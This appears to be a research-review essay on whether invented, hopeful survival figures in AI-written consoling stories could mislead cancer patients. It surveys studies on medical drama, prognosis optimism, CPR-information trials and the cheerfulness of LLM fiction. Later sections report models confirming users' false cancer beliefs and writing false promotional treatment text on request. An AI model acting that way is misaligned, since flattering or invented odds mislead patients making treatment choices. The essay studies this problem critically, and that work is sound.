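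Earlier research had found that heavy viewers of the Flemish hospital series *Spoed* overestimated the success of CPR. *Cardiopulmonary resuscitation on Flemish television* (Van den Bulck and Damiaans, 2004) analysed 70 episodes and found that CPR did not succeed often enough on screen to explain this. The paper suggests that viewers learn something more general from drama, that doctors are never powerless and that treatment continues even after the heart has stopped.

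If Van den Bulck and Damiaans are right about what viewers take from a plot, a reader could become too hopeful about chemotherapy just from reading that Rosa goes through it and recovers. Removing "seven in ten" would prevent a specific false belief about the survival rate, but the story might still influence the reader's expectations.

Researchers could settle much of this by randomly assigning people to watch episodes in which CPR succeeds or fails, then asking them how often it works. In 2022, Beth Hoffman, who studies medical television at the University of Pittsburgh, and her team reviewed 165 studies of health content in scripted television. She writes in PhillyVoice's *CPR on TV is often inaccurate* (2026) that they found none on how seeing CPR on screen influences viewers.

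Experiments on other health topics show that television can change what people intend to do, which is different from changing what they believe about survival rates. In one experiment that Bitter and colleagues describe, Kim and Hmielowski varied the voiceover on a clip about cervical cancer screening. Female students who heard the version that made screening seem manageable were more likely to say they would get screened.

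The closest test of beliefs about survival used real stories rather than fiction. *Can mass education and a television campaign change the attitudes* surveyed a rural Danish community in 2008 and again in 2009. Between the surveys, residents were offered CPR courses, and cardiac arrest survivors told their stories on television. Residents' estimates of survival rose, and more of them wanted resuscitation for themselves. The survivors' stories may have contributed, but the courses and other broadcasts happened at the same time.

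The evidence therefore makes it plausible that medical drama affects what viewers believe about survival, but doesn't establish that it does. Bitter and colleagues conclude much the same about patients' decisions, noting that there is little data on whether patients use fictional television to make them.

### How Rosa's story differs from a drama

Medical dramas seldom give a survival percentage. Someone who watches *ER* sees one patient at a time and has to form her own impression of how often CPR works. Rosa's doctor gives the woman a number, and the laboratory experiments suggest she could pick it up directly.

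When characters in a medical programme do mention odds, the odds are often terrible and the patient beats them. In an episode of *Rescue 911*, a man struck by lightning recovers completely after his wife hears that he has a 1 percent chance of functioning normally. Diem and colleagues worry that such stories teach people to distrust data and hope for miracles. But a viewer who remembers the 1 percent knows that recovery is rare, even if she hopes to be the exception. Rosa's doctor gives good odds and Rosa recovers as those odds suggest, so the woman can be misled by believing the doctor, even if she doesn't believe in miracles.

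A drama is also about somebody else's illness. Diem and colleagues imagine an 85-year-old woman with advanced breast cancer who thinks CPR would work as well for her as for a 23-year-old accident victim on television. She has to overlook many differences between herself and the victim to make that mistake. Rosa's case matches the woman's own, so she has far fewer to overlook. This should strengthen the effect, although the experiments on familiar settings in fiction gave conflicting results.

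The effect could be weaker for the woman because she asked for her story. She knows why it ends happily and may discount the cheerful parts. Medical dramas, by contrast, often promote themselves as accurate. John Lantos, who co-wrote the 1996 study, points out in *CPR still better on TV* (2022) that several popular series advertise that doctors review their scripts. Rosa's story comes with no such promise. But if the woman has used the same model to look up side effects and found its answers correct, she may assume that the survival rate in the story is correct too. No study has tested which of these influences is stronger.

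The best reason to expect a story to have a weaker effect than medical drama is that people spend much less time with it. People watch medical dramas for years, and cultivation theory, a common theory of television's influence, holds that repeated viewing gradually makes rare events seem normal. One story takes a few minutes to read. If fiction changes expectations mainly through repeated exposure, Rosa's recovery will do little by itself, though the woman could ask for another story the next evening. The effect of a stated number depends less on repetition, because a reader can learn it in one reading.

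Doctors know what their patients have seen on television. Diem and colleagues advise doctors to ask patients about their impressions of CPR and explain how real CPR differs. An oncologist can't do the same for a story that only the patient has read, unless she mentions it.

A bystander who thinks CPR usually works may be more willing to try it on a stranger, who is far more likely to die if nobody does. Hoffman mentions a 12-year-old boy who saved a life in 2023 with techniques he had seen on *Stranger Things*. He could have been quite wrong about the odds and still have done the right thing. An invented figure for chemotherapy lacks this benefit because the woman's choice about treatment depends on the odds.

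## How expected survival bears on treatment and end-of-life choices

An invented figure can affect the woman's treatment only if her choice depends on how long she expects to live. Researchers have looked for a link between expected survival and treatment choices in real patients since the 1990s. Many of those patients were already too hopeful about their survival.

### How far patients overestimate survival

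An often repeated comparison of expected and actual survival comes from people with bowel cancer. *Expectations of outcomes in patients with colorectal cancer* (Young, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 20 studies and found only one that compared the two. In that study, patients on chemotherapy expected to live a median of 44 months and lived a median of 30.

The 44-month figure is weaker evidence of how long patients expected to live than it looks. For *Patients' perspectives on palliative chemotherapy of colorectal and non-colorectal cancer*, Mende, Trautmann and colleagues (2013) surveyed patients in Dresden. They asked how much extra life would make it worth going through chemotherapy again, not how long patients expected to live. The median answer among people with bowel cancer was 36 months, to which the researchers added 8 months, the usual survival without chemotherapy. The total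 reflects what patients wanted from treatment more than what they thought would happen, and more than a quarter of the participants skipped the question.

Surveys that asked directly are better evidence, and they also found a lot of optimism. Of 205 people with advanced liver cancer in France and Belgium, 63 percent believed they had more than five years to live, according to *Patient and physician expectations regarding disease and treatment of advanced HCC*. Their doctors were less hopeful, but 60 percent of the patients had not discussed life expectancy with them. *Perioperative Expectations of Patients Undergoing Gastrointestinal Surgery for Cancer* reports that over 80 percent of patients expected to be alive five years after their operation, while the surgeons expected 32 percent to survive that long.

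Patients with other diseases are also optimistic about how long they will live. *Patient-physician communication in advanced kidney disease* reports that two thirds of 66 dialysis patients in New York thought they would live more than five years. In *Understanding of Prognosis and Estimation of Mortality in Ambulatory Patients*, a third of heart failure patients expected to live over 50 percent longer than a statistical model predicted. These patients died at a higher rate than the others, so their optimism probably didn't come from knowing something about their health that the model had missed.

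The Toronto palliative care patients were one exception, as they underestimated their survival more often than they overestimated it. Some readers of Rosa's story will also start out too pessimistic about how long they will live.

### What doctors tell patients

Some of the optimism may come from doctors. Lamont and Christakis (2001), in *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer near the End of Life*, telephoned doctors who had just referred cancer patients to one of five Chicago hospices and asked how long each patient had to live. About 20 questions later, they asked what the doctor would say if the patient or family insisted on an estimate.

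The doctors estimated how long each of 300 patients would live. They said they would share that estimate with 37 percent of the patients, give 40 percent a different one and give 23 percent none. Of the altered estimates, 70 percent were longer than what the doctor believed. The doctors' median estimate was 75 days and the median they would have told patients was 90, but the patients lived for a median of 26. Most of the error therefore came from the doctors' own overestimates rather than from deliberately softening the news. These figures reflect what the doctors said they would tell patients, since nobody listened to the actual conversations.

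Real doctors, like Rosa's, sometimes give a number that is too good, but they stayed fairly close to what they believed. When they would have overstated a prognosis, they would typically have added about a month. Rosa's doctor turns a five-year survival rate of perhaps a few percent into 70 percent.

A patient with a mistaken idea of her prognosis may also wait a long time for anyone to correct it. The National Cancer Institute describes a study in which fewer than one in four patients with advanced cancer said they had recently discussed their prognosis with their oncologist.

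### Optimism and the choice of treatment

The best-known study of whether patients' survival expectations affect their treatment choices is *Relationship Between Cancer Patients' Predictions of Prognosis and Their Treatment Preferences* (Weeks, Cook and colleagues, 1998). It followed 917 adults at five American teaching hospitals who had advanced lung cancer or colon cancer that had spread to the liver. Patients and their doctors each estimated the patient's chance of living another six months, and patients said whether they preferred life-extending treatment or comfort care. The doctors' estimates were quite accurate, but the patients' were too high.

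Weeks and colleagues compared patients who were almost sure of living six months with patients who saw at least a 10 percent chance that they wouldn't. The odds of preferring life-extending treatment were 2.6 times as high in the confident group. For example, if half of the doubtful patients had wanted it, that ratio would mean that about 72 percent of the confident ones did. The ratio rose to 8.5 for patients who put their chance above 90 percent when their doctors put it at 10 percent or less, though the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 24.

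Patients who preferred life-extending treatment were more likely to have aggressive treatment. But they were no more likely than the others to survive six months, after adjusting for known differences in prognosis. If patients chose aggressive treatment because they expected to live, many of them seem to have had the side effects without living longer.

The study set a high threshold for confidence, counting even a patient who gave herself an 85 percent chance of living six months as doubtful. An invented survival figure could still move someone above that threshold. If patients die at a steady rate and half are dead within a year, about 71 percent are alive at six months. If they die at a steady rate and 70 percent are alive after five years, about 96 percent are alive at six months. A woman who replaced the first prognosis with the second, the one in Rosa's story, would therefore move from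 the doubtful group to the confident one. This calculation depends on the assumed steady death rate, and it doesn't show that she would also change her mind about treatment.

Weeks and colleagues wrote only that patients' estimates "may influence" their preferences, and they had good reason to be cautious. Preferences could also influence estimates, if patients who have decided to fight the disease talk themselves into good odds. Or a third factor could affect both. A patient who feels strong, for example, has grounds to expect more time and can tolerate more treatment. Religious faith, a fear of dying or an enthusiastic surgeon could also make a patient more hopeful and more willing to be treated.

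The ratio of 8.5 makes physical strength a less convincing explanation, because the doctors had judged these patients to be very close to death. Temperament could still explain it, since a person who hears a terrible prognosis and still expects to live may also be someone who would want every treatment whatever the odds.

Later observational studies have the same weakness, but they suggest that expectations matter more for some choices than for others. In one study of 245 people with advanced bowel cancer, summarised by Young and colleagues, patients who realised that chemotherapy was unlikely to cure them were as likely as the others to receive it, but the two groups differed in how likely they were to enter hospice care. In the American Coping with Cancer study, patients who recalled hearing a prognosis from their oncologist were more likely to want comfort care and to have signed an order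 refusing resuscitation. The National Cancer Institute notes that this doesn't establish cause and effect either. Patients who lean towards comfort care may be more willing to ask how long they have.

### Learning the real odds of CPR

Researchers can better test whether expected survival affects treatment preferences by giving people a survival figure and seeing whether their preferences change. They have done this mostly with CPR, where the figure is easy to state and surveys show that the public starts with high expectations of survival.

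Researchers interviewed 287 people, with an average age of 77, at a Denver practice for older patients. *The influence of the probability of survival on patients' preferences* (1994) reports that 41 percent wanted CPR if their heart stopped during an acute illness. That share fell to 22 percent after interviewers told them that 10 to 17 percent of patients survive to leave hospital. For a chronic illness with less than a year to live, the share fell from 11 to 5 percent after patients heard that survival was at most 5 percent.

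The same people answered twice, minutes apart, so differences between patients can't explain the change. But the study had no comparison group, and some patients may have guessed what answer a clinician expected after quoting such low odds. Many people also gave the same answer both times. Well over half had refused CPR before they heard any odds, and about one in five still wanted it afterwards.

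A smaller study tried to separate the effect of figures on how often CPR works from the effect of a description of what it involves. Researchers gave both to 102 residents of a retirement community. The residents' estimates of survival became more realistic, and their preferences changed in three of five imagined situations. The figures seemed to affect preferences more than the description did, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The residents also already knew a good deal about CPR, so they had less to learn from a description.

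Randomised trials provide the missing comparison groups. Becker, Lecheler and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Communication Interventions to Discuss Code Status With Patient Decisions*, pooled 11 trials with 1,463 patients and found that people who received extra information about CPR, often by video, refused it more often. It is unclear from the individual trials how much of this was due to survival figures. In a trial of 150 people with advanced cancer, 20 percent of those who watched a video wanted CPR, compared with 48 percent of those who only heard a description. But in another trial, where every patient heard a script and one group also watched a video, 39 of the 50 patients in each group wanted CPR. Seeing chest compressions or a patient on a ventilator may put people off for reasons unrelated to the odds.

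In a much larger Swiss trial, *A Randomized Trial of Shared Decision-Making in Code Status Discussions*, Becker, Gross and colleagues (2025) trained about half of 206 junior doctors to discuss resuscitation using a checklist, pictures and a graph of realistic outcomes. The others took a general communication course. Among the doctors' 2,663 patients, 50.0 percent of those who talked to a doctor trained to use these aids chose no resuscitation, compared with 37.2 percent in the other group. Patients of the doctors trained to use the aids were also less uncertain about their choice and no more afraid, although they felt slightly more pressure. The trial tested the training and aids together, so the effect of the graph alone is again unknown.

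In the follow-up study, *Does Checklist-Guided Shared Decision Making Have a Sustained Effect on Code Status*, Bissmann, Zumbrunn and colleagues (2026) checked the records of 1,340 surviving patients after an average of 3.2 years. By then, 36.1 percent of patients in the graph group had a recorded refusal of resuscitation, against 29.8 percent in the other group. But among those interviewed, the two groups no longer differed in what they knew about resuscitation, and only about a third remembered the conversation.

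Patients can apparently keep to a choice after forgetting the information behind it, perhaps because nobody reopens a decision once it is in the records. If that also holds for false information, the woman might stay on a treatment she chose with "seven in ten" in mind, even after forgetting the number. This is an inference, since the Swiss patients had received accurate figures from a doctor.

### An experiment on chemotherapy

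The woman's choice is about months of treatment, whereas CPR is a single emergency procedure. *Effects of Prognostic Communication Strategies on Prognostic Perceptions, Treatment Decisions and End-Of-Life* (van der Velden, Smets and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to her situation. In it, 1,036 Dutch adults who had never had cancer, with an average age of 66, watched a filmed consultation between an oncologist and a man whose cancer of the gullet had spread. Each viewer was randomly assigned one of eight versions, imagined being the patient, rated the likelihood of dying within a year and chose whether to have chemotherapy.

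In some versions, the oncologist gave the prognosis in numbers, such as a median survival of 11 months with chemotherapy. In others, the oncologist used only words. Viewers who heard numbers rated the likelihood of dying within a year, even with chemotherapy, at an average of 65 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 56 among those who heard only words. They were also less likely to choose chemotherapy: 45 percent did, compared with 61 percent of those who heard only words.

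In the rest of the results, people who expected to die sooner did not consistently choose less treatment. Viewers who received no prognosis from the oncologist rated death within a year as less likely than viewers who received one (54 against 61), and they also chose chemotherapy less often (43 against 53 percent). Van der Velden and colleagues suggest that hearing how near death is may make people want to do something about it. They also point out that every version mentioned side effects, but only the versions with a prognosis mentioned how much time chemotherapy could add.

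Real patients differ in the same way. *Discussing prognosis and the end of life with patients with advanced cancer* reports interviews in which some patients wanted treatment immediately after hearing an estimate of their life expectancy, while others began to wonder whether they needed treatment.

What a survival figure implies about the treatment therefore matters. Viewers may have found "some time" more attractive than a stated gain of six months because they could imagine it as longer. Rosa's doctor is specific, but he credits the drug with far more than six months when he says that seven in ten people on this treatment are alive after five years. A reader who believes him has a strong reason to accept chemotherapy. If he had said that seven in ten people with this cancer live five years whatever they do, the same reader might have concluded that she could do without it. No experiment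 has compared the effects of these two statements.

### Statistics that fail to change expectations

Real patients' expectations have been harder to change than those of people watching a film. Dong, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Prognostic understanding interventions in patients with advanced cancer*, reviewed 13 studies, covering 1,780 patients, that tried to give people a more accurate idea of their prognosis. The methods ranged from booklets to regular meetings with a palliative care team, and most failed. Ten of the studies had a high risk of bias, so even the few successes are uncertain.

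One trial gave people starting chemotherapy for advanced bowel or pancreatic cancer an educational booklet and video that included optional survival statistics. Three months later, their estimates of their own life expectancy were no shorter and no more realistic than those of patients who had received usual care. The materials did improve patients' understanding of the risks of chemotherapy, according to a summary of the trial published by PCORI, an American research institute. A third of those offered the statistics had still not looked at them after three months, which must have weakened any effect.

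Despite these failures, the CPR studies and the Dutch experiment suggest that numbers can influence people. But none of their participants had to revise a belief about how long they would live with a cancer they already had, and such a belief may be much harder to change than an opinion about resuscitation. If patients do tend to disregard survival rates, Rosa's story is less worrying, because a patient who ignores a true rate from her hospital might also ignore a false one from a fictional doctor.

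Another possibility is that people resist unwelcome numbers and accept welcome ones. Patients who resist true statistics on incurable cancer, which are mostly bad news, could then still believe an invented "seven in ten" because it is good news. The students who took a saliva test showed this pattern when they questioned bad results more than good ones.

The trial with the optional statistics partly supports this second reading. Patients with bowel cancer who received the materials seemed to become less realistic than the comparison group. Dong and colleagues note that up to 10 to 20 percent of people with advanced bowel cancer live beyond five years, and think that such statistics may have encouraged false hope. But patients with pancreatic cancer, whose statistics were worse, became more realistic. If people simply rejected bad news, these patients should have changed least.

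The difference has other possible explanations. Patients with bowel cancer are more likely to have met a long-term survivor, and doctors tend to speak more plainly about pancreatic cancer. The two groups were small parts of a trial that found no effect overall, so the difference could also be due to chance.

The Dutch experiment tested more directly whether good news is especially persuasive, and its results didn't support that idea. Some versions of the consultation added a best-case scenario, based on the 10 percent of patients who live longest. Viewers who heard it didn't rate death as any less likely and weren't significantly more inclined to choose chemotherapy. However, many viewers thought they had heard such scenarios when they hadn't, so the versions may have been too alike for a difference to show. Choosing between the two readings would require giving people a welcome and an unwelcome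 figure equally far from what they already believe, which no study has done.

Dong and colleagues also conclude that patients learn more from talking with clinicians than from written materials. If so, a story might have as little effect as a booklet. But the contrast is less clear than the review suggests. Several studies in which oncologists, nurses or social workers talked to patients also failed, and one of the successful ones used a take-home booklet that the oncologist went through with the patient. The woman may also pay more attention to a story she asked for than to a hospital leaflet.

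### How a small shift can change a choice

Even if a reader puts little trust in the figure, it can sway a close decision. The following numbers are made up for illustration.

Suppose a reader thinks she has a 20 percent chance of being alive in five years, and the figure in the story is 70 percent. She distrusts the story's figure but still gives it a weight of one fifth, and her own belief four fifths. Her new estimate is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 70 = 30 percent. If she would accept harsh treatment only for a chance above 25 percent, she would have refused it before reading the story but would accept it afterwards. Any weight above one tenth would have changed her decision.

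The effect depends heavily on where she starts. The table keeps the weight at one fifth and the threshold at 25 percent.

| Estimate before the story | Estimate after the story | Accepts harsh treatment before | Accepts harsh treatment after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 16% | No | No |
| 20% | 30% | No | Yes |
| 40% | 46% | Yes | Yes |
| 65% | 66% | Yes | Yes |

The figure raises the best-informed reader's estimate about fivefold without changing her decision. It hardly changes the estimate of a reader who already expects to live. Many patients overestimate their survival, so a good share of readers may belong in the bottom row. For them, the more likely harm is that the story confirms their mistake, though no study has tested this. The story is most likely to change the choices of readers who have fairly realistic expectations and are close to undecided.

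Real thresholds vary widely. When Mende and colleagues asked how much extra life would justify another round of chemotherapy, answers ranged from one day to 340 months. No survival rate would change the mind of someone who would accept the treatment for one more day. The calculation also simplifies belief by treating it as a weighted average. A reader might reject the figure outright or accept it completely, and she might care more about the difference treatment makes than about her overall chance.

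Accepting the treatment isn't always a mistake. Some people would want chemotherapy for a 3 percent chance, and they can choose it knowing the odds. But the woman whose estimate moved from 20 to 30 percent accepted side effects that the real odds didn't justify by her own standard.

### The missing experiment

Testing whether an invented figure changes what readers expect or choose would not be especially difficult, and the Dutch video experiment offers a model.

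Researchers could recruit adults without cancer who are about as old as typical patients, ask them to imagine having the woman's diagnosis, and give them all the same short, accurate note from an oncologist saying that the cancer is incurable. The researchers would then randomly assign them to read Rosa's story with the doctor's remark, the same story without it, or a story unrelated to illness. Comparing the two versions of Rosa's story would show the effect of the figure in the doctor's remark. Comparing the version without the figure to the unrelated story would show the effect of Rosa's recovery alone, which matters because viewers of medical drama may pick up general optimism without hearing any number.

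Afterwards, participants would estimate how many of 100 people on the drug are alive after five years, and then their own chance of living that long if they were the patient. The two answers could differ, since a reader may believe the figure but see herself as an exception, or disbelieve it and still feel more hopeful. Participants would also choose between chemotherapy and comfort care and say whether they would want CPR.

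Half of the participants should answer immediately and the other half only after several weeks. Asking the same people twice would require fewer participants, but answering questions about a false fact seems to help readers remember it. The delay matters because readers may forget where they read a number, and because the Swiss patients' choices lasted longer than their knowledge did. Van der Velden and colleagues planned for about 200 people in each of the groups that heard no actual prognosis, to detect fairly small effects. With groups of that size, three stories and two time points would require about 1,200 participants.

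The drug should have an invented name so that no participant leaves with a false belief about a real one. Participants would know nothing about it beforehand, but the woman also knew little about survival on her own drug. At the end, the researchers would have to tell everyone that the figure was made up. They could then ask for the estimates again to see whether the correction works.

Studies of healthy volunteers who imagine an illness would provide only indirect evidence, because the volunteers don't have a patient's fear or reasons to hope. Giving real patients a false survival rate as an experiment would be hard to defend. But researchers could interview patients who have already asked a chatbot for a hopeful story about which numbers they remember and where they think those numbers came from.

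## What language models write in stories and what they say when asked for a prognosis

The harm that invented figures do in practice depends on how often models include them in consoling stories, which nobody has counted. The closest evidence comes from research on how cheerful and predictable model-written fiction is and from tests of how well models answer direct questions about cancer.

### Cheerful plots and predictable endings

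GPT-4-0613, OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4, hardly ever wrote a story that ended badly. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave it the genre and opening situation of recent films and asked for a plot summary. Trained annotators then classified 440 summaries, some by GPT-4 and some from Wikipedia, by how the main character's fortunes changed. Those fortunes gradually fell in 14.6 percent of the human plots and 1.3 percent of GPT-4's. They fell, recovered and then fell for good in 9.3 percent of the human plots and 1.7 percent of GPT-4's. They rose gradually from misery to success in 4.4 percent of the human plots and 13.0 percent of GPT-4's.

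The next generation of models wrote friendlier characters than human authors did. Nonaka and Perry (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures*, collected about 250 science fiction stories each from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored each pair of characters 1 if they appeared together mostly in positive passages and −1 if mostly in negative ones. The models' averages ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, compared with −0.06 for human stories. But the human stories came from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright books, so part of the gap may reflect how science fiction has changed.

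Newer models' stories are harder to call cheerful. For *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) worked out a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories and gave it to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The models' plots were tidier, with no subplot in 79 percent of their stories, compared with 57 percent of the human ones. Characters reached a resolution through understanding or acceptance in 47 percent of the models' stories and 27 percent of the human ones. Yet 88 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's stories had bleak and oppressive settings.

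None of these percentages measures how often stories end happily, and a character can accept an illness without recovering from it. A story in which Rosa makes peace with dying would fit the pattern well without needing a survival rate. A tidy plot could still encourage an invented figure, because good odds at the start prepare the reader for a recovery at the end. This is an inference, because Russell and colleagues were not studying stories about illness in particular.

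The endings of AI-written stories have also become easy to guess. For *Spoiler Alert* (2026), Sui, Zhu and colleagues stopped each story after nearly every sentence and had a model guess the ending 100 times. In the last fifth of stories from *The New Yorker*, about 61 of the 100 guesses were still wrong, compared with about 22 for stories by ten leading models. The number was below 20 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. For GPT-5.2 it was 33, close to the results for two collections of amateur fiction. When the researchers made Sonnet 4.6 plan its plot in detail before writing, the number of wrong guesses rose from 14 to 34, so at least some of the predictability is a default that instructions can change.

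A predictable ending can be sad, and the woman who asks for a consoling story has already chosen her ending. A tendency towards good news matters more in the details she leaves open, such as what Rosa's doctor says about the odds. If models favour good news in numbers as well as in plots, those odds will be too high. But these studies measured mood and plot and didn't record survival figures, which models may seldom put in stories.

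### Training on human approval

Developers train a chatbot's model on a huge amount of text and then refine it in several stages, together called post-training. In one common stage, people choose between two answers, and the developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the chosen ones. Tian and colleagues suggested, without testing the idea, that this could explain GPT-4's happy endings, since it pushes a model towards a positive, helpful manner.

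In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) came closer to a test by comparing four versions of one open model, OLMo 32B, from successive stages of its training. Each version continued *New Yorker* stories cut off partway. Conflict was the main emotion in about 20 percent of sentences in the human continuations, compared with 47 percent for the model before post-training and 7.5 percent at the end of it. Over the same stages, emotionally neutral sentences rose from 13 to 45 percent, while expressions of sadness and warmth stayed fairly stable after the first stage of post-training.

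Post-training therefore made this model's fiction calmer than human fiction, though not necessarily happier. Li and colleagues say their design can't show which data or rewards caused the change. Human approval is a plausible but unproven cause.

A small set of preferred examples may shape many stories. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models and found that words from a list of 11, including "Elias", "Mara" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3 percent of them. The words are uncommon in published literature and in the text that models first learn from, but they occur in preference data that all current models have probably used. A doctor who quotes encouraging odds could be a similar stock detail, though nobody seems to have looked for one.

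Such habits are hard to remove. According to *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), models' stories stayed much more similar to each other than to human stories even when each model could see everything it had written before.

Factors other than readers' taste may also contribute. Much of this training uses a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human judges. *StoryAlign* (2026) reports that existing reward models tend to score model-written stories higher, even in pairs where the human-written story should win. Training on such scores could reinforce a model's own habits more than anything readers want. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, points instead to training against false statements, which steers models away from uncertain wording. If that is right, some of the effort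 to make models accurate has also made their fiction more predictable.

### Asking for a survival estimate

Language models can give fairly sober answers when asked directly about survival. In September 2026, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues from Microsoft and several American cancer centres published *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. They turned the records of real patients with five types of cancer into short written descriptions and had the model predict how long each patient would live. They also trained a statistical model separately for each cancer in each of two sets of records, and compared its predictions with those of GPT-5.6-Sol, which received no such training.

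Their main measure was the average gap between predicted and actual survival. Many patients were still alive when the records ended, so the researchers used a statistical stand-in for those patients' unknown survival times. For lung cancer in one set of records, GPT-5.6-Sol was off by an average of 2.35 years and the trained model by 2.16 years. For prostate cancer in the same records, GPT-5.6-Sol did better, at 5.52 years against the trained model's 6.58. For bowel cancer in the other set, GPT-5.6-Sol did clearly worse, at 7.71 years against 6.54.

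The other main measure, the concordance index, shows how well a model ranks patients by risk. It takes pairs of patients where the records show who died first, and gives the share of pairs in which the model predicted shorter survival for that patient. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. GPT-5.6-Sol scored below the trained model for every cancer in both sets of records, for example 0.75 against 0.82 for prostate cancer.

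A model can have modest errors and still rank patients badly. Suppose one patient lives one year and another lives three, and the model predicts 2.1 years for the first and 1.9 for the second. Each prediction is off by 1.1 years, but the predicted order is wrong. GPT-5.6-Sol seems better at estimating how long patients with a given cancer live than at predicting which of them will do worse.

An average error of more than two years is large for a woman whose median survival is about 12 months. But the errors were smallest over short periods, so an estimate for her might be off by less than that. Over longer periods, GPT-5.6-Sol increasingly underestimated survival for nearly all the cancers, whereas the doctor in Rosa's story greatly overestimates it.

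The model also did this well with little information. For lung cancer in the first set of records, its average error was 2.39 years when the description covered only the state of the disease, such as its stage and progression, and 2.35 years with the full record. With only the treatment, the error rose to 3.00 years. So a patient who mentions her stage when asking for a story has given the model much of what it needs for a rough estimate.

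### What public chatbots tell patients

Patients ask about their prognosis in their own words, usually without a full medical record. In April 2026, Jiang, Wang and colleagues put 53 such questions about lung cancer to five public chatbots for *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*. The questions covered topics such as survival time, recurrence and whether to delay treatment. Five health professionals rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had produced them, and a majority vote decided whether each answer was classed as safe.

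| Chatbot | Version | Answers rated safe | Median accuracy, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.6% | 5.0 |
| ChatGPT | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 79.2% | 4.2 |
| Copilot | – | 77.4% | 4.8 |
| Doubao | Doubao-1.5-Pro | 69.8% | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 62.3% | 4.0 |

An answer failed the safety rating if it gave a definite survival prediction, ignored differences between patients, recommended an unproven therapy or played down the need for professional care. It also failed if it caused excessive fear or hopelessness, gave poor guidance on symptoms, or didn't say that AI can't replace a clinician's advice. A chatbot could therefore quote a correct survival rate and still fail for lack of a disclaimer, so the ratings don't measure how often the figures were right. Some of the individual predictions that Zambrano Chaves and colleagues asked for would probably also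 have counted as unsafe, even if they were accurate.

The ranking is less certain than the table suggests, because only the difference in safety between Gemini and DeepSeek was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers asked each question once, in English, and didn't record every setting, so the same chatbots might do better or worse if tested again. No patients took part. Most answers lacked consistent information about sources and dates, which would make it hard for a patient to check even a correct figure.

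### When the request already contains a false belief

Neither of these tests covers a user who hopes for a particular answer. Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*. They tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, between March and September 2025. They use "validation bias" to mean a model's tendency to confirm a user's mistaken belief about cancer treatment instead of correcting it.

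The researchers wrote five messages about each of 30 treatments, half of them standard and half alternative. The messages came in two versions, one where the user favoured the treatment and one where the user doubted it, with only key words changed, such as "effective" to "ineffective". The models received the messages either in one continuous conversation or as five separate requests. When the user's view went against the evidence, 14.4 percent of the conversations were unsafe, compared with 5.1 percent when it agreed.

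Differences between models were much larger than that. Three models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had unsafe rates of 0.8 percent, while a small DeepSeek R1 model reached 36.8 percent. GPT-5-mini did the grading, and its overall rating matched the humans' agreed rating in 72.7 percent of a trial set of 88 conversations. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may be out of date.

The type of failure is more relevant to Rosa's story than the rates are. The last of the five messages asked for promotional content for a blog, and 105 of the 111 conversations with a critical failure involved this kind of text. When the user's view went against the evidence, the average score for handling this request fell from 2.73 to 2.42 out of 3, while the score for accurate information fell only from 2.80 to 2.68. This suggests a model can describe a treatment accurately and still write false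 promotional text about it on request.

A blog post differs from a consoling story because the user has asked for the false claim and wants people to believe it. Still, the blog post is the closest evidence that a model's accuracy in answering questions may not carry over to writing tasks.

Context from earlier messages seemed to help, since 5.2 percent of the continuous conversations were unsafe, compared with 14.7 percent of those made up of separate requests. A woman who has already discussed her treatment with a model might therefore get a more careful story than a woman who starts by asking for one, but nobody has tested this.

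If the woman wrongly writes that most people on her drug are cured, the model may not correct her. Kouzy and colleagues cite an earlier test, Cancer-Myth, in which no leading model corrected false assumptions in questions about cancer more than 43 percent of the time.

Wang and colleagues used a model they call GPT-o3-mini for the answers to Chinese patients described earlier. A short request for storytelling and empathy raised the model's use of analogies, metaphors and brief illustrative stories from about 0.012 to 3.7 per answer, and its expressions of emotional support from 0.4 to 2.0 per answer. The abstract mentions a check for unwarranted certainty, but the main article gives no result for it, so it is unclear whether the warmer answers were also more overconfident.

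### Why a false figure need not come from ignorance

The test of GPT-5.6-Sol makes it less likely, at least for common cancers and recent models, that a model invents survival odds in a story because it lacks better information. A model might give a woman a sober estimate when she asks for her prognosis, but write that seven in ten patients are alive after five years when she asks for a story, because hopeful stories tend to contain hopeful numbers.

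This is an inference from separate studies, and no study seems to compare the two in the same model. The closest overlap is GPT-5.4, which wrote stories for Russell and colleagues and, as GPT-5.4 Thinking, answered questions in the chatbot test. However, its stories were not meant to console patients, and the chatbot test did not include fiction writing.

Better medical training data would help a model that gets survival odds wrong everywhere, but it might not help one that answers medical questions accurately and invents numbers only in stories.

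### An audit of stories and direct answers

An audit could settle this by sending matched requests to several models. Researchers would write patient descriptions for about ten diseases, including illnesses other than cancer, such as heart failure. Some diseases would have a poor outlook, such as pancreatic cancer, and others a better one, such as early prostate cancer. Each model would receive each description in two new conversations, one asking for a hopeful story about someone in the same position and the other asking about survival. The description would be identical in both, because a difference in the stage of the disease could also change the figures.

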